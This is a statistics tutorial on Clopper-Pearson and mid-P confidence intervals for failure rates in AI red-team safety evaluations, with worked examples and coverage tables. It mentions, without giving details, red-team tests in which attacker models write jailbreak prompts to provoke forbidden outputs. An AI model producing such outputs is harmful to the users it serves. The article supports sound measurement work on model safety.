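# Clopper-Pearson and mid-P confidence intervals for failure rates in red-team safety evaluations

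## What a red-team failure rate is and what a confidence interval promises

In red teaming, people or programs send an AI model prompts meant to provoke behavior that its developer forbids, and a judge decides which attempts worked. The result is usually a failure rate, the share of attempts that provoked such behavior. A test may use a few hundred prompts while the model goes on to answer millions, so careful evaluators report the rate with a confidence interval, a range computed from the number of failures and meant to contain the rate a far larger test would find. With a well-defended model, the count is often 0, 1 or 2, and the formula in most textbooks is unreliable at such counts. Two methods that still work there, both based on the same simple model of a test, are the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees its stated confidence level, and the mid-P interval, which gives up that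 guarantee to be narrower.

### The observed share and the true rate

Suppose an evaluator draws 300 red-team prompts and sends each one to a model once. A judge, either a person or a second model, marks each answer as a failure if it is harmful. Each prompt with its answer is one trial. The observed failure rate is x/n, where x is the number of failures and n is the number of trials. With 300 trials, three failures give a rate of 1%, and no failures give 0%.

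The observed share describes only 300 answers, whereas a safety claim concerns the true failure rate p, the probability that the same judge would record a failure if the same model were given one more prompt from the same source. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, likewise treat the "attack success rate" in red-teaming as an estimate of a probability defined only for a given distribution of harmful prompts, a system with particular settings and a criterion of success. They also distinguish the ideal criterion from the judge's imperfect application of it. Here p is the rate at which the judge would record failures, and the judge's errors are a separate problem.

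If any of these ingredients changes, p changes with it. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is not a property of the model. For example, a stricter judge that flags borderline answers raises the rate even though the model is the same. The settings can matter more. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation) and to 99.53% on the company's consumer site, which supplies one. The corresponding failure rates are 5.33% and 0.47%, an elevenfold difference.

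The source of the prompts matters as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak test in which attacker models, instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, wrote the prompts. As expected, those earlier models refused less often than the new one, and OpenAI warns that their scores do not represent real traffic. A failure rate from such a test applies only to prompts of that kind.

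Even "prompts of that kind" is ambiguous. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions, and the two need different intervals. In the running example, the 300 prompts are a sample, and p is the failure rate over the wider universe they were drawn from. The example also uses one answer per prompt. An evaluator who asks each prompt fifty times and counts it as failed if any answer fails is estimating a larger quantity.

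### The binomial model

Given p, probability theory says how x varies from one such test to the next. The number of failures follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = n! / (x! (n − x)!) × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

The last two factors give the probability of one particular sequence with x failures and n − x non-failures. The fraction in front is the number of sequences with x failures. For x = 0 there is only one, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ.

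The evaluator must fix the number of trials n in advance, every trial must have the same chance p of failing, and the outcome of one trial must not change the chances in another. If the evaluator draws each prompt at random from the source, every trial has the same chance of failing before the draw, even though some prompts are far more dangerous than others. Much of the randomness in the number of failures x then comes from the draw, and almost all of it does at temperature 0, a setting at which a model gives nearly the same answer to a prompt each time.

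Making trials independent takes some work. *CORE-RL* (2026), a framework for certifying control policies in simulation, draws a new random starting state and new random disturbances for each test episode and resets the simulator between episodes so that nothing carries over. A red team would similarly draw each prompt separately and start a new conversation for each trial. Prompts built from a shared template break the independence assumption, and this happens often enough in real prompt sets to need separate treatment.

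With n = 300 the model gives these chances of a clean run, meaning a test with no failures:

| True failure rate p | Failures expected in 300 trials | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74.1% |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 22.2% |
| 1% | 3 | 4.9% |
| 2% | 6 | 0.23% |

A model that fails on one prompt in fifty will almost never complete 300 trials without a failure, but one that fails on one prompt in two hundred will do so more than a fifth of the time. An evaluator who reported "0%" after such a clean run would have missed a real hazard. A clean run does little to distinguish between even lower failure rates. In Kaur's example with 520 prompts, a clean run is 0.77 times as probable at a true rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it is only slight evidence for the lower rate.

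### Coverage

An interval method is a rule, fixed before the test, that assigns a range of values to every possible count. For the running example, it is a list of 301 intervals, one for each x from 0 to 300. The count observed in the test determines which interval is reported.

Coverage is the probability that the interval picked this way contains the true rate. For a given p, it is the sum of the binomial probabilities of every count x whose interval contains p. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, write it as C(p, n). Coverage depends on p, so one method can have high coverage at one true rate and low coverage at another. The confidence level, written 1 − α, is the single coverage figure stated for the method. It is usually 95%, which makes α, the error allowance, 5%. Because x is always a whole number, no ordinary method can have a coverage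 of exactly 95% at every p. The Clopper-Pearson interval keeps coverage at or above 95% at every p, while the mid-P interval allows it to be above or below 95%.

The allowance α can go to one side or be split between both. A one-sided upper bound uses all of α for a single claim of the form "p is at most U". This form suits a safety claim because the concern is that the model fails more often than the test suggests. A two-sided interval has a lower and an upper limit and allots α/2 to each. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval therefore equals a one-sided 97.5% bound, and it lies above the one-sided 95% bound from the same data. If a report doesn't say which kind of upper figure it gives, readers have to guess.

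Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, proposed that a researcher collect data, compute two limits by a set procedure and then state that the parameter lies between them. The procedure is justified by how often such statements are true over many uses, so "95% confidence" describes the procedure and is not a 95% probability that a finished interval is right. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) recalls that Neyman asked whether the stated probability also applies to an interval already computed, and that his answer was "obviously in the negative". The paper illustrates this with a procedure that takes two measurements of a continuous quantity and reports the whole number line if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. This is a valid 50% procedure, but anyone who sees its output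 knows whether the interval contains the parameter.

The gap can be just as wide in a red-team setting. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 model versions on 300 prompts each, and 99 of them have a true failure rate of 1% while one has a rate of 0.1%. After a clean run, meaning one with no failures, the Clopper-Pearson method gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.99%, which is false for any version with a rate of 1%. On average, 4.9 of the 99 worse versions will have a clean run, against 0.74 of the single better one, so about 87% of the bounds that follow a clean run are false. Over all 100 tests, though, only about five bounds are false, because the bound rises above 1% when there is at least one failure. This is within the 5% error rate that the method allows. If instead 99 versions had a rate of 0.1% and one had a rate of 1%, fewer than one in a thousand of the bounds after a clean run would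 be false, even though the evaluator would calculate them in the same way.

Assigning a probability to the finished interval requires an assumption about which rates were likely before the test. Statisticians call this assumption a prior distribution and the resulting range a Bayesian credible interval. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) make the same point in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, and add that the 95% describes the long run only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. A bound also does not predict the result of the next test. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the zero-failure bound for false alarms by a detector of AI-written text, warns that the bound does not predict zero errors. In the running example, a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance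 of failing at least once in the next 300 trials, even after a clean run.

### Why the usual intervals vanish at zero

The textbook interval, also called the normal or Wald interval, is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

x/n ± 1.96 × √( (x/n)(1 − x/n) / n )

The square root is the standard error, an estimate of how much the observed share would vary between repeated tests. The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. The true standard error depends on p, which is unknown, so the formula uses x/n instead. This substitution fails when x is 0, because the estimated standard error is then also 0. The interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean that 300 trials without a failure had shown that the model can never fail.

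The problem is milder at slightly higher failure counts. One failure in 300 trials gives 0.33% plus or minus 0.65 percentage points, an interval that begins below zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the observed failure rate below which this happens. For 300 trials, it happens with one, two or three failures.

An interval from 0% to 0% misses every true rate above zero, so every test with no failures lowers the coverage. With 300 trials, the nominal 95% interval has a coverage of about 26% when the true rate p is 0.1%, 78% when p is 0.5%, 80% when p is 1% and 93% when p is 2%. Brown and colleagues note that for any fixed n, coverage falls to 0 as p approaches 0, and that it does not rise steadily as n grows. At a true rate of 0.5%, they find that coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the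 interval for a single failure has an upper limit that shrinks as n grows, and at 592 trials this limit falls just below 0.5%. Every test with exactly one failure, about 15% of them, then misses the true rate.

Many evaluators use the bootstrap, which needs no formula for the standard error. A computer draws 300 outcomes at random from the 300 observed ones, putting each back before the next draw, and records the share of failures. It repeats this some 10,000 times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the recorded shares. If the data contain one failure, the interval looks reasonable, at roughly 0% to 1%, because some resamples include the failure several times and others leave it out. If the data contain no failures, every resample has a failure share of 0% and the interval again has no width. Resampling only reuses observed outcomes, so it cannot show how high the failure rate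 might be when the test found no failures. Bowyer and colleagues also found bootstrap coverage below the stated level in simulations with small samples.

The collapse occurred in *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026), which tested four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 English prompts, so every bootstrap resample gave a refusal rate of 1.00. For these two results, Dahir instead reported a Wilson interval from 0.96 to 1.00. The Wilson method also uses a normal approximation, but it computes the standard error at each candidate value of the rate rather than at the observed share, so the interval still has width when the share is 0 or 1.

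Dahir's problem arose at 100%, but the same problem arises at 0%. An interval from L to U for the failure rate p becomes an interval from 1 − U to 1 − L for the non-failure rate 1 − p. For example, a refusal rate between 96% and 100% means a non-refusal rate between 0% and 4%, so a lower bound on safe responses gives an upper bound on failures. In evaluations of over-refusal, where the failure is refusing a harmless request, good results are near 0%. Anthropic's child-safety results include both forms. Claude Opus 5 scores 100% for harmless responses to harmful requests, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 0% for refusals of harmless ones, both without a margin of error. Of the 18 rates for single prompts in those results, eight are exactly 0% or 100%, and only those eight lack a margin. Another result is a harmless rate of 99.90% plus or minus 0.15 points, a range that extends above 100%.

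Swapping the labels works only when there are exactly two. Dahir's judge used three: refused, complied and unclear, which covered answers that were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language. In Somali, Llama-3.1-8B refused 7 prompts, complied with 12 and gave unclear answers to 81. Its non-refusal rate is therefore 93% and its harmful-compliance rate 12%. An evaluator has to decide which of these is the failure rate before computing an interval for it.

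## The Clopper-Pearson interval and why it covers more often than stated

The Clopper-Pearson interval does not shrink to zero width when a test finds no failures, as the textbook interval does, because it does not estimate a standard error from the data. An evaluator uses the binomial formula to calculate how unlikely the observed count would be at every possible failure rate, and keeps the rates at which it is not too unlikely. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, wanted limits that enclose the true proportion in a specified percentage of repeated samples, and they printed charts of these limits. The limits enclose the true proportion at least that often, and considerably more often at the low failure rates of a well-defended model.

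### Testing every candidate rate

Suppose that 3 of 300 trials are failures, an observed rate of 1%. If the true rate were 3%, 300 trials would produce 9 failures on average, and the binomial probability of 3 or fewer would be 1.99%. A two-sided 95% interval excludes a high rate when this probability is below 2.5%, so it excludes 3%. It includes 2%, because a true rate of 2% would produce 3 or fewer failures in 14.9% of tests. For rates below the observed 1%, the evaluator applies the same 2.5% threshold to the probability of 3 or more failures.

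| Candidate rate p | Chance of 3 or more failures | Chance of 3 or fewer failures | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.36% | 99.97% | Rule out |
| 0.5% | 19.1% | 93.5% | Keep |
| 1% | 57.8% | 64.7% | Keep |
| 2% | 94.0% | 14.9% | Keep |
| 3% | 99.4% | 1.99% | Rule out |

Both tests use a whole tail, meaning the observed count and every more extreme one. The probability of exactly 3 failures would be a poor measure of how surprising the result is, because it is only 22.5% even at the best-fitting rate, 1%. In a very large test, every individual count is improbable.

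The interval ends where a tail probability equals its allowance exactly. For x failures in n trials, the upper limit U and the lower limit L are the solutions of two equations:

P(X ≤ x) at rate U: the sum over k = 0, …, x of n! / (k! (n − k)!) × Uᵏ × (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2

P(X ≥ x) at rate L: the sum over k = x, …, n of n! / (k! (n − k)!) × Lᵏ × (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2

With x = 3, n = 300 and α = 5%, the solutions are L = 0.21% and U = 2.89%. The interval extends further above the observed 1% than below it because the rate has far more room to be higher than lower. For a one-sided upper bound, the evaluator drops the second equation and puts α in place of α/2 in the first. The same 3 failures then give a 95% upper bound of 2.56%.

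At the two extreme counts the algebra is short. After a clean run the second equation has no solution, because every test has at least 0 failures whatever the rate, and the lower limit is simply 0. In the first equation only the term for k = 0 remains, so (1 − U)ⁿ = α/2 and

U = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

With no failures in 300 trials, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval is 1.22%, and the one-sided 95% upper limit, 1 − α^(1/n), is 0.99%. If all n trials fail, the two-sided interval runs from (α/2)^(1/n) to 1.

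For every other count a computer has to solve the equations numerically, as Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains, and it does so through the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters that set the shape. The connection is easiest to see in a simulation. For each trial, let the computer draw a number evenly between 0 and 1 and record a failure if the number is at most p. The count of failures is then binomial. There are at least x failures exactly when the x-th smallest of the n numbers is at most p, and the x-th smallest of n such numbers follows the distribution Beta(x, n − x + 1). The lower limit, the rate at which "x or more failures" has probability α/2, is therefore the point with a share α/2 of that distribution below it. For the upper limit, "x or fewer failures" means that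 the next number up, the (x + 1)-th smallest, lies above p. This gives:

L = the α/2 quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

U = the 1 − α/2 quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 3, 298) returns the example's lower limit, 0.0021, and BETA.INV(0.975, 4, 297) returns its upper limit, 0.0289. These formulas closely resemble a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely and takes both limits from Beta(4, 298). The Clopper-Pearson method lowers the first parameter by one for the lower limit and the second parameter by one for the upper limit, which widens the interval at both ends.

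### Why coverage never falls below the stated level

The proof is simplest for the one-sided upper bound. Fix the true rate p and the number of trials n, and write U(x) for the bound the evaluator reports after x failures. The bound is false when U(x) is below p, so we need to show that this happens with probability less than α.

The chance of x or fewer failures goes down as the failure rate p goes up, because raising p in the simulation while keeping the same random numbers turns some non-failures into failures and no failures into non-failures. U(x) is defined as the rate at which this chance equals α, so U(x) is below the true rate p exactly when the chance of x or fewer failures at p is less than α.

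The chance of x or fewer failures grows with x, so if a count of 4 gives a false bound, the counts 0 to 3 do as well. The counts that give a false bound are therefore all those from 0 up to some largest count k, and the probability of a false bound is the chance of k or fewer failures. That chance is less than α because k itself gives a false bound. If no count gives a false bound, the bound is never false at this p. In both cases, coverage is above 1 − α.

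If a model has a true failure rate of 2% and is tested on 300 trials, the chance of no failures is 0.23%, of at most one 1.66%, and of at most two 6.02%. The one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound falls below the true rate when the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is under 5%, which here means after 0 or 1 failures. This happens in 1.66% of tests, about a third of the 5% that the stated level allows.

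For the two-sided interval, the same argument with α/2 shows that the upper limit falls below p with probability less than α/2. Counting down from the largest possible number of failures, instead of up from zero, shows that the lower limit lies above p with probability less than α/2. The interval therefore misses p with probability less than α.

The argument assumes only the binomial model, so it doesn't require a large n or any assumption about which rates were likely beforehand. Statisticians therefore call the interval "exact", but the word can easily mislead. Agresti and Gottard (2006), in *Reducing Conservatism of Exact Small-Sample Methods of Inference for Discrete Data*, point out that the method uses exact probabilities but that the stated error rate is only a ceiling on the true one. In their illustration, the smallest P-values that a test can produce are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12. If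 the hypothesis is true, a researcher who rejects it whenever the P-value is at most 0.05 will reject it 2% of the time, because no possible P-value lies between 0.02 and 0.05.

### The saw-tooth

The same gaps between possible outcomes affect the interval, since a test of 300 trials can yield only 301 different bounds. If the true rate is 0.5%, 22.2% of tests are clean. If the bound for a clean run is below 0.5%, it is wrong in all of those tests, and coverage is at most 77.8%. If it is 0.5% or more, no test produces a wrong bound, since more failures give a higher bound, and coverage is 100%. No choice of bounds gives 95% coverage at this rate, so a method that guarantees at least 95% must have 100%. According to Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, Neyman noted in 1935, a year after Clopper and Pearson's paper, that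 coverage for discrete data varies with the true value and exceeds the stated level. Statisticians call such an interval conservative.

Coverage plotted against the true rate p forms a sawtooth. While p moves between two neighboring bounds, the set of counts whose intervals contain p stays the same, and coverage changes smoothly. When p passes a bound, the count with that bound leaves the set, and coverage immediately drops by that count's probability. The first teeth for the one-sided 95% bound at 300 trials are as follows.

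| True failure rate p | Counts that give a false bound | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.99% | None | 100% |
| 0.99% to 1.57% | 0 | 95% at the start, rising to 99.1% |
| 1.57% to 2.08% | 0 and 1 | 95% at the start, rising to 98.7% |
| 2.08% to 2.56% | 0, 1 and 2 | 95% at the start, rising to 98.4% |

The breaks in the first column are the bounds for 0, 1, 2 and 3 failures. When p is just above 0.99%, 5% of tests still have no failures, and the bound they give is now below p. As p rises further, tests with no failures become rarer and coverage recovers, until p passes 1.57% and the bound for one failure is also too low. Coverage averages 97.6% between 0.99% and 1.57%, and 97.2% between 1.57% and the next break.

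The flat stretch at the start matters most for red teaming. A one-sided 95% upper bound from 300 trials is never below 0.99%, so it is always correct for a model whose true failure rate is at or below that figure. It can be wrong, at most 5% of the time, only for models with higher rates. A developer whose models reliably fail less often than 0.99% therefore cannot use the bound to distinguish a rate of 0.9% from zero.

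The two-sided interval also has a lower limit, which adds a second set of jumps in coverage. Feng, Leemis and Sasinowska (2022), in *RMSE-minimizing confidence intervals for the binomial parameter*, describe how coverage steps down when p rises past an upper limit and steps up when p rises past a lower one. At ten trials, the lower limit for 8 failures is 0.444 and the upper limit for 1 failure is 0.445, so coverage rises and then falls as p increases by about 0.001.

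The pattern lets us find the lowest coverage of any such method without checking every p. Chen (2007), in *Coverage Probability of Random Intervals*, proved that between two neighboring limits coverage can only rise, fall, or rise and then fall, so the lowest values occur at the limits or immediately beside them. A two-sided method at 300 trials has 600 limits strictly between 0 and 1, which a computer can check in a moment. The theorem covers any method whose limits move in one direction as the count rises, so it is useful for intervals that lack a proof like Clopper and Pearson's.

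In 1950 W. L. Stevens proposed a method that gives exactly 95% coverage at every true failure rate. It draws a random number after the experiment and uses it to shift the limits, which fills the gaps between the whole-number counts. Two laboratories with identical results would then publish different intervals. Stevens expected most people to find the idea "repugnant" but argued that it replaced uncertainty about the true coverage with another uncertainty. Agresti and Gottard report that nobody now seriously considers using it in practice.

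### Where a 95% interval is really a 97.5% interval

The two-sided interval has a further source of excess coverage when failure rates are low. Its upper limit is lowest when there are no failures, where it equals 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or 1.22% at 300 trials. If the true rate p is at or below 1.22%, the upper limit can't fall below p, so the interval can miss p only when its lower limit is too high. This happens with probability at most α/2. The other α/2 is reserved for upper limits that are too low, so it goes unused. A nominal 95% interval therefore covers p at least 97.5% of the time in this range, as Agresti and Min also show for the general case.

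Actual coverage in this range is often higher still:

| True failure rate p | Counts whose interval contains p | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 to 2 | 99.6% |
| 0.5% | 0 to 4 | 98.2% |
| 1% | 0 to 7 | 98.9% |

The sawtooth pattern is reversed here. Coverage falls gradually as p rises, because high counts, whose intervals lie above p, become more likely. It jumps up whenever p reaches the lower limit for the next count. At 0.207%, the lower limit for 3 failures, it jumps from 97.5% to 99.6%. When p passes 1.22%, the interval for zero failures no longer contains it, and coverage drops from 98.8% to 96.3%.

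The upper edge of this region is about 3.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so it falls as the test grows. With 3,000 trials it is about 0.12%. In tests of a few hundred prompts, the region includes many of the failure rates that red teams report. At 300 trials the edge is about 1.2%, well above the 0.47% failure rate that Anthropic measured on its consumer site. Agresti and Min calculate that with five trials or fewer, coverage exceeds 97.5% at every possible rate. Agresti and Gottard add that at five trials the interval contains 50% whatever the count, so it would never miss the true rate of a model that fails half the time.

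An evaluator who needs only an upper limit can avoid this waste by reporting the one-sided 95% bound, which still guarantees at least 95% coverage. This omits only the lower limit, which is 0 anyway when a run has no failures.

### What the guarantee costs

When there are more failures, the guarantee adds about 1/n to the Clopper-Pearson interval's expected length, according to Thulin's comparison with three approximate intervals. These hold their stated level on average but dip below it at some rates. They are the Wilson interval, the Agresti-Coull interval (the textbook formula with about two extra failures and two extra non-failures added to the data) and the Jeffreys interval (a Bayesian credible interval with a prior that gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1). The difference from each is about the same, and to this accuracy it doesn't depend on the true rate or the confidence level.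 Thulin calls this somewhat unexpected, because the lengths themselves depend strongly on both.

At 300 trials, 1/n is a third of a percentage point. With a true rate of 1%, the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is about 2.6 percentage points long on average, and the Jeffreys interval about 2.3. The difference is a noticeable share of the width, but it is unlikely to change an evaluator's decision.

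The Clopper-Pearson interval's extra length can also be expressed as additional trials. Interval length shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so one more trial shortens an interval of length d by about d/(2n), and making up a difference of 1/n takes about 2/d trials. Thulin's more careful formula gives the same result for an expected length of 5 percentage points, where the Clopper-Pearson interval needs 40 more trials than the Jeffreys interval at any true rate from 5% to 95%. The difference is larger for narrower intervals. For an expected length of 2 points at a true rate of 1%, the Clopper-Pearson interval needs about 475 trials and the Jeffreys interval about 380. Those 95 extra trials may be a trivial expense if they are automated and cheap, but they may take days if expert testers write each attack by hand.

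For one-sided bounds, Thulin finds a smaller penalty of about 1/(2n), or 0.17 points at 300 trials. This figure may be inaccurate in red teaming, because Thulin derived both results by letting n grow while p stays fixed, so that failures eventually become plentiful, whereas a test of a well-defended model may expect one failure or none. When the true rate is close to zero, nearly every test finds no failures, and the penalty is the gap between the Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys bounds for that result. At 300 trials those bounds are 0.99% and 0.64%, a gap of about 0.36 points, which is twice the formula's value. Thulin also warns that the number of extra trials needed for a one-sided bound varies with p and is smallest at 50%, so a planner who assumes 50% can seriously underestimate it.

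In a single data set, the excess coverage can make the interval only slightly wider. In *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, Thulin (2012) lowered the stated level of the Clopper-Pearson interval until its coverage, averaged evenly over all true rates, was 95%. With 200 trials, that level is 93.7%. In the paper's example, 4 of 96 vaccinated children caught influenza. The ordinary 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 10.3%, and the adjusted one from 1.3% to 9.8%. Thulin also found that the excess coverage is largest near 0 and 1, but an even average over all rates gives little weight to those below 1%. Adjusting for low rates in particular would shorten the interval further.

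In his later paper, Thulin found that, in general, shorter approximate intervals lose their advantage once they are widened enough to meet the coverage guarantee. For the Jeffreys interval at sample sizes of 1,000 to 1,500, this meant raising the stated level from 95% to about 96%. For a target length of 4 percentage points at a true rate of 50%, the widened interval needed 186 more trials than Clopper-Pearson.

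### Shorter intervals with the same guarantee

Part of the excess width comes from splitting α into two fixed halves. Statisticians have found intervals that keep the guarantee without this split by using a single two-sided test instead of two one-sided tests. For each candidate rate, Theodore Sterne's method of 1954 ranks all possible counts by probability and accepts the most probable ones until their total probability reaches at least 95%. The interval consists of the rates for which the observed count is accepted. Helge Blaker's method of 2000 takes the smaller of the two tail probabilities for the observed count and adds the largest tail probability on the other side that does not exceed it. It excludes the candidate rate if the total is 5% or less.

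After 300 trials with no failures, Blaker's method gives an upper limit of 1.18% for the failure rate, compared with 1.22% for Clopper-Pearson. The two methods therefore disagree about a rate of 1.2%. At that rate, the probability of no failures is 2.67%, which is more than the 2.5% that Clopper-Pearson allows on one side, so 1.2% stays in the Clopper-Pearson interval. Blaker's method adds the largest probability from the opposite tail that does not exceed 2.67%. The probability of 8 or more failures is 2.99%, which is too large, so the method adds the 1.12% probability of 9 or more. The total is 3.79%, which is below 5%, so Blaker's method excludes 1.2%.

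The gain is larger in small tests. For ten trials with no failures, Agresti and Min list upper limits of 30.8% for Clopper-Pearson, 28.3% for Blaker and 26.7% for Blyth-Still, a refinement of Sterne's interval. The expected length of the Blyth-Still interval averages 93.5% of the Clopper-Pearson length. Blaker's interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval. For these reasons, Agresti and Min recommend inverting one two-sided test rather than two one-sided tests.

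Thulin and Zwanzig (2017), in *Exact confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for parameters of discrete distributions*, disagree. They show that intervals of this kind behave erratically, because a tiny change in the candidate rate can add or remove a whole count from the opposite tail. In one of their examples, Sterne's test gives a P-value of 0.072 for one candidate value and 0.107 for another that differs only in the sixth decimal place. Lowering the confidence level from 95% to 92% can leave the interval unchanged. More data can also widen the interval. In an experiment that runs until it reaches a set number of successes, the 90% Blaker interval was slightly wider for 20 successes in 40 trials than for 19 in 38. The set of accepted rates can also have gaps, which software usually fills in.

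For a safety claim, the unequal tails of Sterne's and Blaker's intervals are a more serious drawback than these oddities. Each limit of a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has its own guarantee, so a reader may take the upper limit alone as a 97.5% bound. Sterne's and Blaker's methods guarantee only that the two tail errors total at most 5%. At some true rates, nearly all of that 5% can come from upper limits that are too low, so the upper limit alone is guaranteed only as a 95% bound.

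They also don't help an evaluator who wants a one-sided bound, because there is no second tail from which to take unused error probability. Thulin and Zwanzig cite a theorem by L. N. Bolshev that the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is the tightest of all bounds that guarantee coverage, never decrease as the failure count rises, and use no added randomness. If a method reported a 95% upper bound of 0.8% after 300 trials without a failure, for example, it would not have guaranteed coverage. A model with a true failure rate of 0.9% has a 6.6% chance of such a run, and the bound would be false every time, so coverage at that rate would be at most 93.4%. The same problem arises with any upper bound below 0.99%, so a method that reports one after such a run must give up guaranteed coverage, as the mid-P interval does by counting only half the probability of the observed count.

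## The mid-P interval and how far its coverage can fall

After 300 trials without a failure, the one-sided 95% mid-P upper bound is 0.76%, compared with 0.99% for Clopper-Pearson. No bound below 0.99% for this result can guarantee 95% coverage, so at some true failure rates the mid-P bound falls below the true rate in more than 5% of tests. That share never exceeds 10%, and it comes closest to 10% at low failure rates, where about one test in ten finds no failures.

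### Counting half of the observed result

To test a candidate rate, the Clopper-Pearson method adds the probability of the observed count to the probabilities of all more extreme counts. In 1949 the statistician H. O. Lancaster proposed adding only half the probability of the observed count. Statisticians call the result the mid-P value. For a candidate rate above the observed one, it is

P(X < x) + ½ P(X = x)

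and for a candidate rate below the observed one, it is P(X > x) + ½ P(X = x). Suppose 3 of 300 trials are failures and the candidate rate is 3%. The probability of 2 or fewer failures is 0.57%, and the probability of exactly 3 is 1.42%. The ordinary tail is the sum, 1.99%, while the mid-P value is 0.57% plus half of 1.42%, or 1.28%.

Both ordinary tails include the full probability of the observed result, so together they add up to more than 1. Each mid-P value includes only half of it, so the two add up to exactly 1. If the candidate rate is the true one, the mid-P value also averages one half over repeated tests. The mid-P value of one test is the probability that a second, independent test of the same model with the same number of trials has fewer failures, plus half the probability that it has equally many. Averaged over all possible results of the first test, this becomes the overall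 probability that the second has fewer failures, plus half the overall probability of a tie. Each test is as likely as the other to have fewer failures, so the average is one half.

When the hypothesis is true, a mid-P value averages one half, as does a P-value from continuous measurements, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The ordinary tail probability for counts averages more than one half because it includes the whole probability of a tie. With 300 trials and a true rate of 1%, it averages 0.58. But a correct average doesn't guarantee a correct error rate. Wang (2020) points out in *Testing with p\*-values* that a mid-P value from discrete data is not strictly a valid P-value, because for some values of α it falls at or below α with probability greater than α.

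Lancaster wanted a quantity that researchers could easily combine across independent samples, and mid-P values allow this because they average one half when the tested hypothesis is true. Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2015), in *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, proved that if 100 independent mid-P values average 0.4, the probability of an average that low is at most 0.25% when every tested hypothesis is true. They also tested mid-P values on 58 days of login records from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which a security red team had used four computers to stage an attack. Using Fisher's method, a standard way to combine P-values, they ranked about 18,000 computers by how unusual their new connections were. The busiest of the four attacking computers ranked second with mid-P values and tied for 8,118th with ordinary ones. The other three ranked 384th, 550th and 1,079th with mid-P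 values.

### Solving for the limits

The mid-P interval contains every rate whose mid-P value is above α/2 in both directions. Its upper limit U and lower limit L solve two equations:

P(X < x) + ½ P(X = x) = α/2 at rate U

P(X > x) + ½ P(X = x) = α/2 at rate L

L is 0 if no trial fails, and U is 1 if every trial fails. For a one-sided upper bound, the evaluator solves only the first equation, with α in place of α/2.

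Unlike the Clopper-Pearson limits, the mid-P limits are not quantiles of a single beta distribution, so the evaluator has to search for them numerically. The R function *binom.midp* (Höhle, 2024) does this with a general root finder, but a spreadsheet also works. For 3 failures in 300 trials, the upper limit is the rate p at which the formula BINOM.DIST(2, 300, p, TRUE) + 0.5 × BINOM.DIST(3, 300, p, FALSE) equals 0.025.

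The mid-P value falls steadily as p rises, so repeatedly halving a range that contains the upper limit will locate it. The value is 10.4% at p = 2%, which is too high, and 1.28% at p = 3%, which is too low, so the limit lies between them. At the midpoint, 2.5%, the value is 3.81%, so the limit is higher. At 2.75% the value is 2.23%, so the limit is lower. Ten halvings narrow the range from one percentage point to about a thousandth of a point and give an upper limit of 2.70%. The same search on the second equation gives a lower limit of 0.25%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for these data runs from 0.21% to 2.89%, so the mid-P interval is about 9% shorter. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 2.37% with mid-P, compared with 2.56% with Clopper-Pearson.

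In *Mid-P Values and CI's based on them*, a passage from their medical statistics textbook, Armitage and Berry work through a smaller example by trial and error. For 5 successes in 20 trials, the mid-P interval is 9.8%–47.0%, narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval of 8.65%–49.08%.

### The random number behind the one half

The choice of one half may look arbitrary, but it follows from Stevens's randomized interval of 1950, which has exactly 95% coverage at every true rate. The random number U that shifts its limits is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and it serves as the weight of the observed count. (From here on, U is this random number and no longer the upper limit.) Thulin (2014), in *On split sample and randomized confidence intervals for binomial proportions*, shows that three methods share one pair of equations and differ only in this weight:

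| Method | Weight of P(X = x) in the upper-limit equation | Weight in the lower-limit equation |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 1 | 1 |
| Mid-P | ½ | ½ |
| Stevens | U | 1 − U |

Stevens's upper limit equals the Clopper-Pearson upper limit when U is 1, and both of his limits equal the mid-P limits when U is ½. The mid-P method therefore replaces the random number U with its average, ½.

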